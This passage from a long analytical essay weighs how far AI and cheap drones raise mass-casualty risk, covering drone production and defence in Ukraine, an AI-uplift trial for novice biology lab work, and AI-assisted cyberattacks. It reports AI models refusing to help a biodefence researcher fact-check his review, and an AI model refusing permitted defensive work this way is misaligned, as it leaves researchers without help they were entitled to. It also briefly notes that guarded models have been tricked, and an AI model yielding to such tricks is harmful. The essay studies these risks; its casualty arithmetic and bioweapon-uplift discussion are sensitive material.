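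Nearly all of these numbers come from one side in a war, which has reasons to exaggerate both its own output and the enemy's. Russia's figures are also large. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* cites Vladimir Putin's statement in April 2025 that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in the past year and needed many more.

Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could get enough drones for a global catastrophe, partly because of a 2019 forecast by Jane's, a defence information company. Jane's expected buyers around the world to acquire more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Ukraine makes eight million FPV drones a year, or 2,000 in a little over two hours. Jane's was presumably counting military aircraft that cost far more than a converted racing drone, so long-range attack drones are a closer comparison. Russia alone ordered about fifty times as many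 of those for a single year as Jane's had forecast for the whole world over ten. The forecast would be badly wrong even if the Ukrainian figures were ten times too high.

So this part of Maas and colleagues' argument no longer works. They also thought that attacks on the scale of a global catastrophe could become possible if the whole consumer drone industry, which sold about five million drones in 2020, turned to autonomous weapons. Ukraine and Russia together planned to make about three times that many FPV drones in 2026. But most of those drones are not autonomous, and the two countries have devoted much of their industry to the war.

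### How many arrive, and who flies them

The quarter in the second row of the table comes from Choussat, who reports that 75 per cent of some types of drone never reach their targets. Soldiers at the front expect drones and have jammers and nets, so a higher share might reach people who were not expecting an attack. Air defences have at times done much better against long-range drones. *Moving Targets* reports that Ukraine at one point intercepted more than 90 per cent of Shaheds, slow Iranian-designed drones that Russia launches by the thousand, but that the rate fell as the raids got bigger. In one raid in late November 2026, according to РБК-Україна, Russia sent more than a hundred drones and almost thirty hit something.

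A drone can reach its target without killing anyone, for example if it hits an empty vehicle, a roof or a power station. Even a quarter may therefore be too high a figure for the formula.

The evidence on autonomy supports Russell less than the evidence on production does. Human pilots fly most FPV drones by radio or through a long fibre-optic cable, and AI takes over only for the last part of the flight, if at all. If a pilot can fly ten one-way attacks a day, launching 400,000 drones, the number that the second row implies for 100,000 deaths, would take 4,000 pilots ten days. Any of them could refuse or reveal the plan. Ukraine's experience shows that drones can be cheap and plentiful, but it does not yet show that a handful of people could operate so many.

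The remaining gap may be small. *Moving Targets* reports that some manufacturers, including a Ukrainian one, already produce systems that find, choose and attack targets on their own. Maas and colleagues note that a 2021 United Nations report suggested a Turkish drone had autonomously attacked retreating soldiers in Libya. Powers (2026) mentions in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* that Britain has signed an agreement with Ukraine for battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms. Such data should help automate the tasks that still need a pilot. If Choussat is right that indiscriminate killing involves few of those tasks, someone attacking civilians could do without pilots sooner than an army could.

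### Civilian deaths so far

Short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 in October 2026, about a fifth of all civilian casualties that month, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). Missiles and long-range drones together killed 177 civilians, and glide bombs, which aircraft release from a distance, killed 92. At October's rate, short-range drones would kill about 800 civilians a year.

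All weapons together killed at least 2,957 civilians in Ukraine in the first ten months of 2026, and almost 18,000 since the invasion of February 2022, according to Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026). The true figures are probably higher, because the monitors count only deaths they can verify and have little access to occupied territory. The verified total for nearly five years of war is less than a fifth of the number of civilians Aguirre's single $40 million attack would kill.

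Russia plans to make about 600,000 FPV drones a month, so short-range drones kill roughly one civilian for every 9,000 that Russia makes. But armies use most of their small drones against soldiers. The ratio mainly reflects what people aim at, so it isn't strong evidence against Aguirre. Choussat estimates that drones cause 80 per cent of the war's casualties. Most of those casualties are soldiers, and the total is at least in the hundreds of thousands. Cheap drones have therefore already hurt very many people, though over several years and with large armies to fly them. Aguirre's calculation is about an attack meant to kill as many civilians as possible in one city, and nobody has yet used drones that way.

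Other weapons can still kill more people in one strike. In early November 2026, several bombs hit a school in south-eastern Ukraine where civilians were collecting aid. *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, reports that the Ukrainian authorities put the death toll at 72. The mission counted fewer people killed by short-range drones in all of October.

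### Scharre and Russell's group on production and defence

Scharre and the people behind *Slaughterbots* argued about most of this in public between December 2017 and February 2018. Scharre accepted that the technology existed, and even that nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. But in the passage that Mind Matters quotes, he doubted the film's assumptions that governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction and would be unable to keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists. He called the idea that people would be helpless against such drones a "farce". He wrote that the American government was working on ways to shoot down, jam and catch small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film.

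Russell, Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018, in an article that the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces at length. They pointed out that a small American attack drone called the Switchblade was already in mass production. They predicted that an arms race would make such weapons smaller, much cheaper and more numerous, and expected production to rise most steeply once the drones were autonomous and one operator could launch thousands.

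They were right early on about numbers and price but wrong about the sequence, since production rose into the millions while people were still flying the drones. Scharre doubted only that governments would mass-produce drones *as weapons of mass destruction*, and nobody has reported a government doing that. A critic of Aguirre similarly argued in the forum thread *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* that nobody seemed to be publicly developing the film's drones three years after its release, so perhaps they were not so easy to make or so useful. The film's palm-sized drone still does not seem to be in mass production. That matters less than it did in 2018, because factories now make millions of larger drones for use against soldiers, and these could also chase civilians.

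Russell's group compared defending modern cities against drones with defending British cities during the Blitz. Britain had every reason to stop the German bombers, they wrote, yet after 40,000 sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective, worse than at the start. The comparison looks too pessimistic, because Ukraine has done much better against long-range drones. Scharre's chicken wire also seems to have been useful, since Choussat describes miles of netting over Ukrainian roads and even cities.

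The percentages from the two wars aren't quite comparable, however. Bombers have to come back and fly again, so small losses add up. A force that loses 1.5 per cent of its aircraft on each raid will have lost 45 per cent after forty raids. A one-way drone flies only once anyway, so shooting it down prevents only that one attack. Defenders therefore need a far higher success rate against drones than against bombers. Ukraine has at times achieved such a rate, but drones still get through to its cities.

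Russell's group also argued that autonomous weapons would shift power from states to non-state actors, who could otherwise never attack on the scale of an army. They estimated the Islamic State's 2015 budget at $2 billion, which they thought was probably enough to buy millions of weapons if a black market offered them. At $500 each, it would have bought four million drones, the number required for a million deaths in the second row of the table, but left no money to deliver them. Few terrorist organisations have anything like that income, and those that do have started to resemble states. In 2015 the Islamic State governed territory and raised taxes there, and armies knew where to find it.

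In the last reply of the exchange, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) predicted that non-state groups would launch larger drone attacks, with more autonomy and eventually with swarms, but thought these attacks were unlikely to reach the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. He also thought the two sides could agree about what was technically feasible. In the opening posted by his think tank, CNAS, he attributed their disagreement at least as much to different expectations of politics and institutions as to engineering. This seems right about defence, since nets and interceptors are fairly simple and the open question is whether governments will pay for them in cities at peace.

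### Defending a city

Shooting down cheap drones with expensive missiles costs the defender far more than the drones cost the attacker. *Moving Targets* puts the price of a Shahed at perhaps $35,000, against $480,000 for a shoulder-launched Stinger missile. A Patriot missile costs millions, and the United States can make only several hundred a year. Ukraine has found cheaper defenses, including mobile teams with machine guns and small drones that hunt other drones. Powers cites a Ukrainian foundation's report that its interceptor drones cost less than $2,000 each and succeed against Shahed-type drones. At $2,000 per interceptor, the defender spends about a seventeenth as much as the attacker if the first one hits, or about a third as much if it takes six. But against a $500 drone, the defender spends four times as much as the attacker even if every interceptor hits.

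Russia has responded with faster drones. Ukraine shot down 3,500 drones in May 2026, and its commander-in-chief expected jet-powered models to make up half of Russia's drone strikes (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%*). In early December Russia sent drones against Kyiv in daylight for three days, and UN monitors called the strikes there among the most intense since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Three days of daylight drones*). The monitors counted at least 33 people killed and 217 injured in Kyiv, Kharkiv and Zaporizhzhia over three days of attacks (LB.ua, 2026, *ООН*). Kyiv has some of the most experienced air defences in the world and its residents know where the shelters are, advantages that most cities lack.

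Small autonomous drones would be harder to stop than Shaheds. Jamming has been the most important defence in Ukraine, but Choussat argues that it will matter less as drones rely less on pilots. He thinks the other defences can work locally but would struggle to cover a whole city, where buildings get in the way and gunfire may hit the people it is supposed to protect. These defences also have to be in place before the attack.

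The defender's biggest problem may be having to protect every large city in advance, because the attacker chooses which one to attack. Suppose that good protection costs $500 million per large city. A country with forty such cities would have to spend $20 billion, while the attacker pays for one attack. A rich country could afford that if its government took the threat seriously, but the spending would probably be hard to justify until after a first attack.

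### Attacks by non-state groups

The Islamic State flew small armed drones in Iraq in the 2010s. The drones caused alarm and delayed operations, but *Moving Targets* reports that they did little serious damage and that American jamming largely countered them. The attack in Syria that led Scharre to expect more like it used 13 homemade drones, and the one in the Red Sea used three remote-controlled boats. War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones*, written some time after the film, found that non-state groups had used "swarmed" drones only sparingly.

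The groups that have done the most with drones have had state support. Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots* describes how Iran supplies Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, and reports almost daily drone attacks on American forces and their partners in the Middle East after October 2023. The Houthis have also hit airports and oil facilities in Saudi Arabia. Scharre was too confident that governments could keep military-grade weapons from such groups, since Iran's government supplies them. But his forecast about scale has held, since none of these groups has killed thousands of people with drones.

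*Moving Targets* suggests that a single terrorist could in principle launch dozens of autonomous drones at once. If the terrorist launches fifty and a quarter arrive, the formula gives about a dozen deaths, which is terrible but no worse than many shootings. A thousand deaths would take 4,000 drones and $4 million. Some groups have that much money, but they would still have to acquire, store and launch 4,000 aircraft without attracting attention. Of the two invented threats compared earlier, drones used by non-state actors therefore look more like the frequent, smaller one than the rare, huge one. Even the frequency is uncertain. *Moving Targets* describes it as surprising that attacks with consumer drones have not been more common, given how easily anyone can buy one.

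### From one city to a global catastrophe

A drone swarm that killed 100,000 people would be a weapon of mass destruction by almost anyone's standard. But a global catastrophe requires a million deaths across several regions of the world, so the attacker would have to do the same thing in ten cities on different continents. If the attacks came one after another, each would be harder than the last, because governments would hunt for the attacker and people everywhere would put up nets and stay indoors. Attacking all ten cities at once would avoid this, but the attacker would have to get about four million drones within reach of them before anyone noticed. Maas and colleagues doubted that a terrorist group could prepare such an attack in secret, and the war in Ukraine has weakened this doubt much less than their doubt about production.

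A large state could afford enough drones to kill a million people, at least with the milder inputs. Zelensky says Russia plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions, which wait over an area before they attack (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). That is three times the $4 billion in the second row of the table. Maas and colleagues report that Alexey Turchin, who studies global risks, suggested a drone would have to cost less than $1 before swarms could become a catastrophic risk. That limit looks much too strict if the threshold for catastrophe is one million deaths. With the harshest inputs in the table, however, killing a million people would take 133 million drones, more than eight times as many FPV drones as Ukraine and Russia planned to make in 2026. Whether a state could kill that many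 therefore depends mostly on how well its victims defend themselves. Many of the states with enough industry to try already have nuclear weapons, which would kill a million people faster.

Maas and colleagues count a connected series of events over several years as one catastrophe, so a million people need not die in a single attack. A government that killed 30,000 people a month with drones would kill more than a million in under three years. It could do this most easily in territory it already controlled, where nobody could organise a defence. That would be genocide, a case Maas and colleagues leave open. Even a million deaths there would not count as a global catastrophe, because they would all occur in one region.

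## How much AI helps someone make a biological weapon

To kill a million people with drones, an attacker would have to make or buy millions of them, whereas a contagious pathogen copies itself. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to more than a million new infections in the twentieth round. If only one infection in a hundred were fatal, a million deaths would take 100 million infections, which is six or seven more rounds at that rate, though real epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay at home.

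Terrorists have rarely exploited this kind of growth. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, an opinion article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Guerra (2026) notes that almost all modern bioterrorist attacks used substances that do not pass from person to person. People in her field like to say that nature is the world's worst bioterrorist, but she thinks AI may soon make the saying obsolete. Biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange already rejects it and thinks people can engineer things far worse than nature has ever produced, according to *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, a summary of his interview with 80,000 Hours.

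An attacker has to acquire a pathogen, produce it in a form that works, and deliver it so that it infects people. An attempt can fail at any stage, and Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, killed nobody with its biological attacks. Suppose an amateur has a 10 per cent chance of getting through each stage. The chance of getting through all three is one in a thousand. If AI doubles the chance at one stage, the overall chance doubles to two in a thousand, and if it doubles the chance at every stage, the overall chance rises to eight in a thousand. But if the attacker cannot get through one stage, help with the others makes no difference. AI's effect therefore depends on which stages it helps with, and the best experiment so far covers only part of one stage.

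### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Like many sceptics, Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument partly on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot's written advice cannot fully supply. Jia, Bostock and Mak, writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among SecureBio's staff. Some tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. Some is muscle memory, which is hard to put into words, and some belongs to a team whose members each know a part. A language model could plausibly supply a lot of the first kind. It can describe a hand movement but cannot practise it for the user, and it can replace a team only insofar as the team's work is giving advice.

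Jia and colleagues think it is more useful to ask how long each skill takes to learn. They estimate that a beginner learns basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. Those skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in which even school pupils engineer organisms.

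These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers and a working laboratory. Someone planning an attack would probably have to learn alone and in secret. The main question is what the easiest dangerous project requires, which is hard to settle in public because a convincing demonstration would also show others how to do it. Researchers have instead tested whether beginners can learn similar skills on harmless material, and whether AI helps them.

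### The Active Site trial

The largest such test ran from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Most of the researchers work for Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 in the control group could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

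Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, so they had to find a method and choose the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. Together, the five tasks resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus involved was harmless. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

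The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did so. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
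| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of the differences on the three core tasks or the extension task was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on that task was significant, with 80 per cent of the AI group succeeding against 63 per cent of the other group.

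The trial can't rule out that AI made a difference. Only nine people finished, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the main measure runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter and also with AI multiplying it by two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish. The specialists and forecasters in a companion survey expected 12 and 27 per cent. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

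Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. Its best estimate was that AI makes a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the work, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Amodei's figure for the same period was that AI may have doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in some areas. A doubling is within the range and a tripling is just outside it, although Anthropic was measuring different tasks.

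Over the weeks, participants with AI became somewhat less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells or a steady hand look like. Participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

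The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without being noticed. They also divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of it, so even the nine people who finished had not shown that they could carry out a complete project. An attacker, however, could work with others, spend longer than eight weeks, and study at night, which the trial's rules forbade. Leading AI developers also had an interest in the outcome, and an industry body they set up, the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund the trial. But the researchers registered their main measure in advance and kept the analysts from knowing who was in which group, which left little room for a funder to influence the result.

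### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Sceptics could read the result as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects us, but it could also mean that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. The first explanation implies that the protection will last, since people's manual skills will be no better in 2027, while the second implies that the danger will grow, since the models will be better by then.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tried to separate the two explanations. They focused on the DNA task, the only one on which the AI group did worse, and on a planning step within it that participants could do entirely on a computer. Each participant had to choose the right components and a suitable method before any lab work could succeed. AI ought to be especially useful for this kind of step.

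Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 got as far as requesting materials. The first analysis credited 56 of them with choosing the right components, but many of the 56 had requested wrong ones as well. Because only 12 people completed the task, that analysis suggested that the other 44 had known what to do but failed at the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' laboratory notebooks to see what they had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 had used the wrong components and another four had used the right components but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose approach could have worked, 12 succeeded.

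The laboratory success rate therefore rises from 21 per cent (12 of 56) to 41 per cent (12 of 29). Good laboratory technique would not have helped the 31 people with an unworkable plan. Transcripts of their conversations show that the models often gave wrong advice, and Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models frequently recommended the wrong materials for this task.

Forty-one per cent is an upper estimate. People who spotted the right plan despite poor advice were probably more able than the rest, so the others might have done worse in the lab even with a good plan. Some of the errors may also have been the participants' own. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how those 31 would have done.

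Better advice might have raised the AI group's success at the DNA task. As a rough estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan, and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task. That is 32 per cent of the AI group, about 1.8 times the 18 per cent success rate with the internet alone. The effect on the whole sequence would have been limited, because finishing it required producing the virus, and only 18 per cent of the AI group managed that. Unless better advice also helped with that task, at most 18 per cent would have completed all three, which is still more than three times the 5 per cent who did.

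Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most. In particular, they can recommend the right components and method. Newer models also cope much better with vague or badly worded questions, which matters because beginners often do not know what to ask. In the trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work.

So newer models would probably help beginners more than the trial suggests. How much more is unknown, since nobody seems to have published a trial of similar size with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues say the few other hands-on studies they know of were either very short or limited to about ten people. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for repeatable uplift trials, with the necessary experts and facilities in place before a crisis.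 This seems right, because a trial takes months to run and longer to publish, and the models in this one were out of date before the results appeared.

### What test scores can tell us

Before the trial, much of the evidence came from written tests. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, gave 27 models eight sets of biology questions and found that OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as well as expert virologists on a hard virology test. A researcher who worked on the Active Site trial recalls in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that o3 also beat 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet beginners in the trial who could use o3 were about as likely to finish the core tasks as those without any AI.

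Testing people while they use AI gets a little closer to real conditions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI and SecureBio found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent, so the beginners still got most answers wrong, and that nobody did any laboratory work. The multiplier matters more for risk if wrong answers only waste time, while the absolute accuracy matters more if one wrong answer can ruin the project.

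The models often scored higher on their own than the beginners who were using them. Uplift in 2025 was therefore limited partly by people asking poor questions or failing to recognise good answers. That limit could shrink quickly as people get used to AI and models need less guidance.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a similar split. It reported in December 2025 that leading models had passed its expert standard on open-ended biology questions but still struggled to design a piece of DNA from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The institute warned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work. Its finding on design may also be out of date already. The models gave people too little help with design in the Active Site trial too, but Rodriguez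 and colleagues have since found improvement.

Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, introduces a review of several hundred papers on these evaluations. The review is mostly about how far the evaluations' results are from an estimate of real-world risk. A test score measures what a model knows. Estimating expected deaths also requires knowing how much of that knowledge users can put into practice, how many users want to kill, whether they can obtain materials, and how well the victims' health services would respond. Even a perfect laboratory trial would measure only the first of these.

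A high score therefore does not prove that a model is dangerous. Low scores were more informative, because a model that cannot answer the questions can hardly teach the subject, but the leading models no longer get them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners.

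### Who gains most from AI

Studies of beginners may miss the people AI helps most. Moulange describes an S-shaped curve that relates an attacker's expertise to the chance of success. Someone who has never worked in a laboratory will probably fail with or without AI, and a leading specialist may need no help. He expects AI to make the most difference in the middle of the curve, to people who have real skills but not all the ones the project needs. A former official quoted in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) similarly thinks AI gives people with "some limited experience" a better chance of success in their experiments.

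If this is right, the trial measured uplift at a skill level where AI help makes little difference. Many people also have intermediate skill. At the invented rate used earlier, one person in a million who wants to kill as many people as possible, ten years of American biology graduates would include about one such person. Amodei would expect fewer, since he thinks skill and murderous intent rarely go together. But someone with a degree already has much of the practical skill that beginners lack, and mainly needs the kind of advice that models are getting better at giving.

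The few real cases that a company has made public involve trained people. In September 2026, Anthropic described five instances between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its model Claude for biological work with possible weapons applications. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the users as scientists. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic did not claim they intended any harm. Legitimate research on dangerous diseases can look much like preparation for an attack, so these cases are weak evidence that the users were would-be attackers. They are better evidence that skilled people use AI models for such work and that a company can have trouble telling what the work is for.

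A month later Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, gave a similar warning in his annual speech on threats, as reported in CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). He said that what he feared had not yet happened. MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on the AI Security Institute and other agencies. McCallum sees intelligence that outside researchers do not, so his concern deserves some weight, but nobody can tell from his public remarks how much he thinks AI changes the risk.

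### Viruses designed with AI

All of this concerns chatbots that help people carry out known procedures. Other models, trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, can propose organisms that have never existed. In August 2026, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published a paper in *Science* on viruses designed this way. They generated hundreds of designs for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 worked in the laboratory, according to Common Dreams. The viruses are harmless to people and could be useful in medicine because they kill bacteria that cause disease.

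Guerra calls the paper a warning, but she doesn't think AI can yet design viruses that infect humans. Viruses that infect bacteria are much simpler. The project also required elite scientists with excellent equipment, who had to make and test hundreds of designs to find the few that worked. Axios also stresses how much manual work remains.

Guerra worries about what happens if the share of working designs rises. To get one working virus, a team has to make and test a hundred on average if one in a hundred works, but only five if one in five does. That would cut the labour twentyfold, and a smaller and less well-equipped team could manage the project. She adds that AI agents might eventually operate the design tools, so the user would need less expertise.

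Design tools and chatbots would also affect expected deaths differently. A chatbot that helps an amateur make a known pathogen increases the number of people capable of an attack, while a tool that designs a more dangerous pathogen increases the deaths from each successful attack. The people best placed to use such a tool already have skill and money. Moulange thinks AI could help even state programmes, such as those the US State Department believes Russia, Iran and North Korea are pursuing, cause more harm. This is still a forecast. The *Science* paper shows that AI can design a working virus, but testing whether it can design one that spreads among people and kills them would require an experiment that nobody should run.

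### Restrictions on AI models

MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider the present safeguards sufficient. Most current proposals for safeguards aim to restrict the information models provide, control the materials needed to make a weapon, or limit the damage once an outbreak has begun.

AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and use separate filters to catch what gets through. The participants in the Active Site trial used models without these filters, so the public versions should give an attacker less help than the trial suggests. One objection is that filters work only where the company controls the model, and someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without supervision. Guerra also notes that people have tricked even the most heavily guarded models. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim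 and Owens, 2026) adds that guardrails are hard to put up when nobody can be sure how some systems will behave.

These restrictions are also voluntary in the United States. Anthropic chose to block its five cases, and Gounder points out that no law would have stopped the users otherwise. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and his co-authors proposed in 2024 that the federal government review the most worrying biological models before release.

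Refusals also hinder defenders. Turner, who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, asked a team of AI agents to check the facts in his review. Nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, so he did the checking himself. Crude filters could delay a vaccine researcher by weeks, while an attacker who gets a refusal may try another model.

Guerra would also limit the most dangerous training data to people who need it to fight disease. Models learn to design viruses from curated collections of sequences, some of which record how deadly or contagious each virus was. She acknowledges that restricting this data is harder than classifying nuclear weapons research, which governments could do from the start because most of it served war. Most biology serves medicine, so secrecy could delay treatments that save lives.

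### Controls on materials

Many laboratories order their DNA from companies that make it to specification. To screen an order, the company checks who the customer is, keeps a record, and compares the order with a list of dangerous sequences. Guerra wants screening to be compulsory, with the same rules for the sale of machines that make DNA. The heads of the leading AI companies endorsed a similar approach in June 2026, and members of Congress have proposed a law. Britain's October 2024 guidance remains voluntary.

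Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about materials applies well to screening, although screening has to stop more people if AI gives more of them the skill to make a weapon. The argument applies less well to new designs, because a list of known dangers may not include something just designed with a model. Guerra therefore hopes for screening that can also detect unfamiliar threats, but she concedes that some skilled actors could do without commercial suppliers.

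The Active Site trial cannot show how much protection such controls provide, because the organisers gave participants the materials. For a beginner working alone, getting those materials might be a bigger obstacle than anything the trial measured.

### Public health

Public health measures work regardless of who made the pathogen or how. Early detection gives health authorities time to isolate cases and develop vaccines, and forensic methods may reveal where an engineered virus came from. Guerra argues that a fast response could also deter attackers, who would gain less from an outbreak that officials quickly contain. The same systems save lives in natural epidemics, so the money is well spent even if nobody ever attacks. She cites the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which recently funded fast vaccine development during an Ebola outbreak in Uganda and the Democratic Republic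 of Congo.

Amodei's objection is about speed. In the doubling example, an outbreak has infected about 2,000 people after ten rounds and about two million after twenty. A vaccine that takes months may arrive after the worst is over. Earlier detection helps a great deal because each round that officials gain halves the number of cases they face. AI can also speed up surveillance and vaccine design, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants the government to invest in both.

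### Several weak barriers

Each of these safeguards lets some attempts through. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence for this reason. If each layer stopped only 30 per cent of attempts, and the layers failed independently, about 4 per cent of attempts would get through all nine. In practice the failures would be correlated, because an attacker skilled enough to defeat one layer is more likely to defeat the next. The nine layers would therefore protect less well against professionals than against the amateurs whom AI might newly enable.

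The analysis similarly distinguishes lone attackers from states. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state, so governments have to deter states instead. The moderately skilled people Moulange describes are an awkward case for both approaches, because they may be able to get past some of the controls and, unlike a state, have no territory or government to lose.

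Guerra thinks access controls will fail if they cover only half the globe, and the United States needs China's cooperation in particular. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans states from making, stockpiling or using such weapons, but it has no inspection body to check whether they comply. A United Nations working group on strengthening the convention is due to meet in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026.

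## Cyberattacks and nuclear war as routes from AI to mass death

Cyberattacks and nuclear war would kill through systems that already exist, whereas an attacker using drones or pathogens must first obtain a weapon. The danger therefore depends on how much harm those existing systems could do and how quickly their owners could regain control of them.

### Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers are taking software that security professionals built to test defences and running it with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The resulting AI agents work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers, and they cost little to run. The FBI has warned that criminals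 and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent of these tools. Newsweek reported that on 5 December the FBI added that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

The NCSC had not seen attackers exploit any new kinds of flaw, and it thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents are noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, though someone could design stealthier ones. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, still expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable.

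At the start of November, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), AI was already helping people find software flaws at a record rate, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. The NCSC announced a rise three weeks later. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test the UK AI Security Institute has built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that the testers had planted no flaw for the models to find. The NCSC now wants organisations to expose less to the internet and to install security updates within hours. Its *Cyber chief* (2026) says it expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, and the FBI's warning suggests that such attacks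 have already begun elsewhere.

AI could increase the number of cyberattacks without increasing the number of attempts to kill. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, though it is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Most criminals want money and spies want information, neither of which they would get by causing a deadly blackout.

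### How long an outage would have to last

The few documented deaths from cyberattacks involve disrupted hospital care. In June 2024 criminals attacked a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals, and one of the hospital trusts later confirmed that a patient had died partly because of a delayed result. In 2020 a woman in Germany died after an attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital forced her ambulance to go to another city, but prosecutors concluded that she would probably have died anyway.

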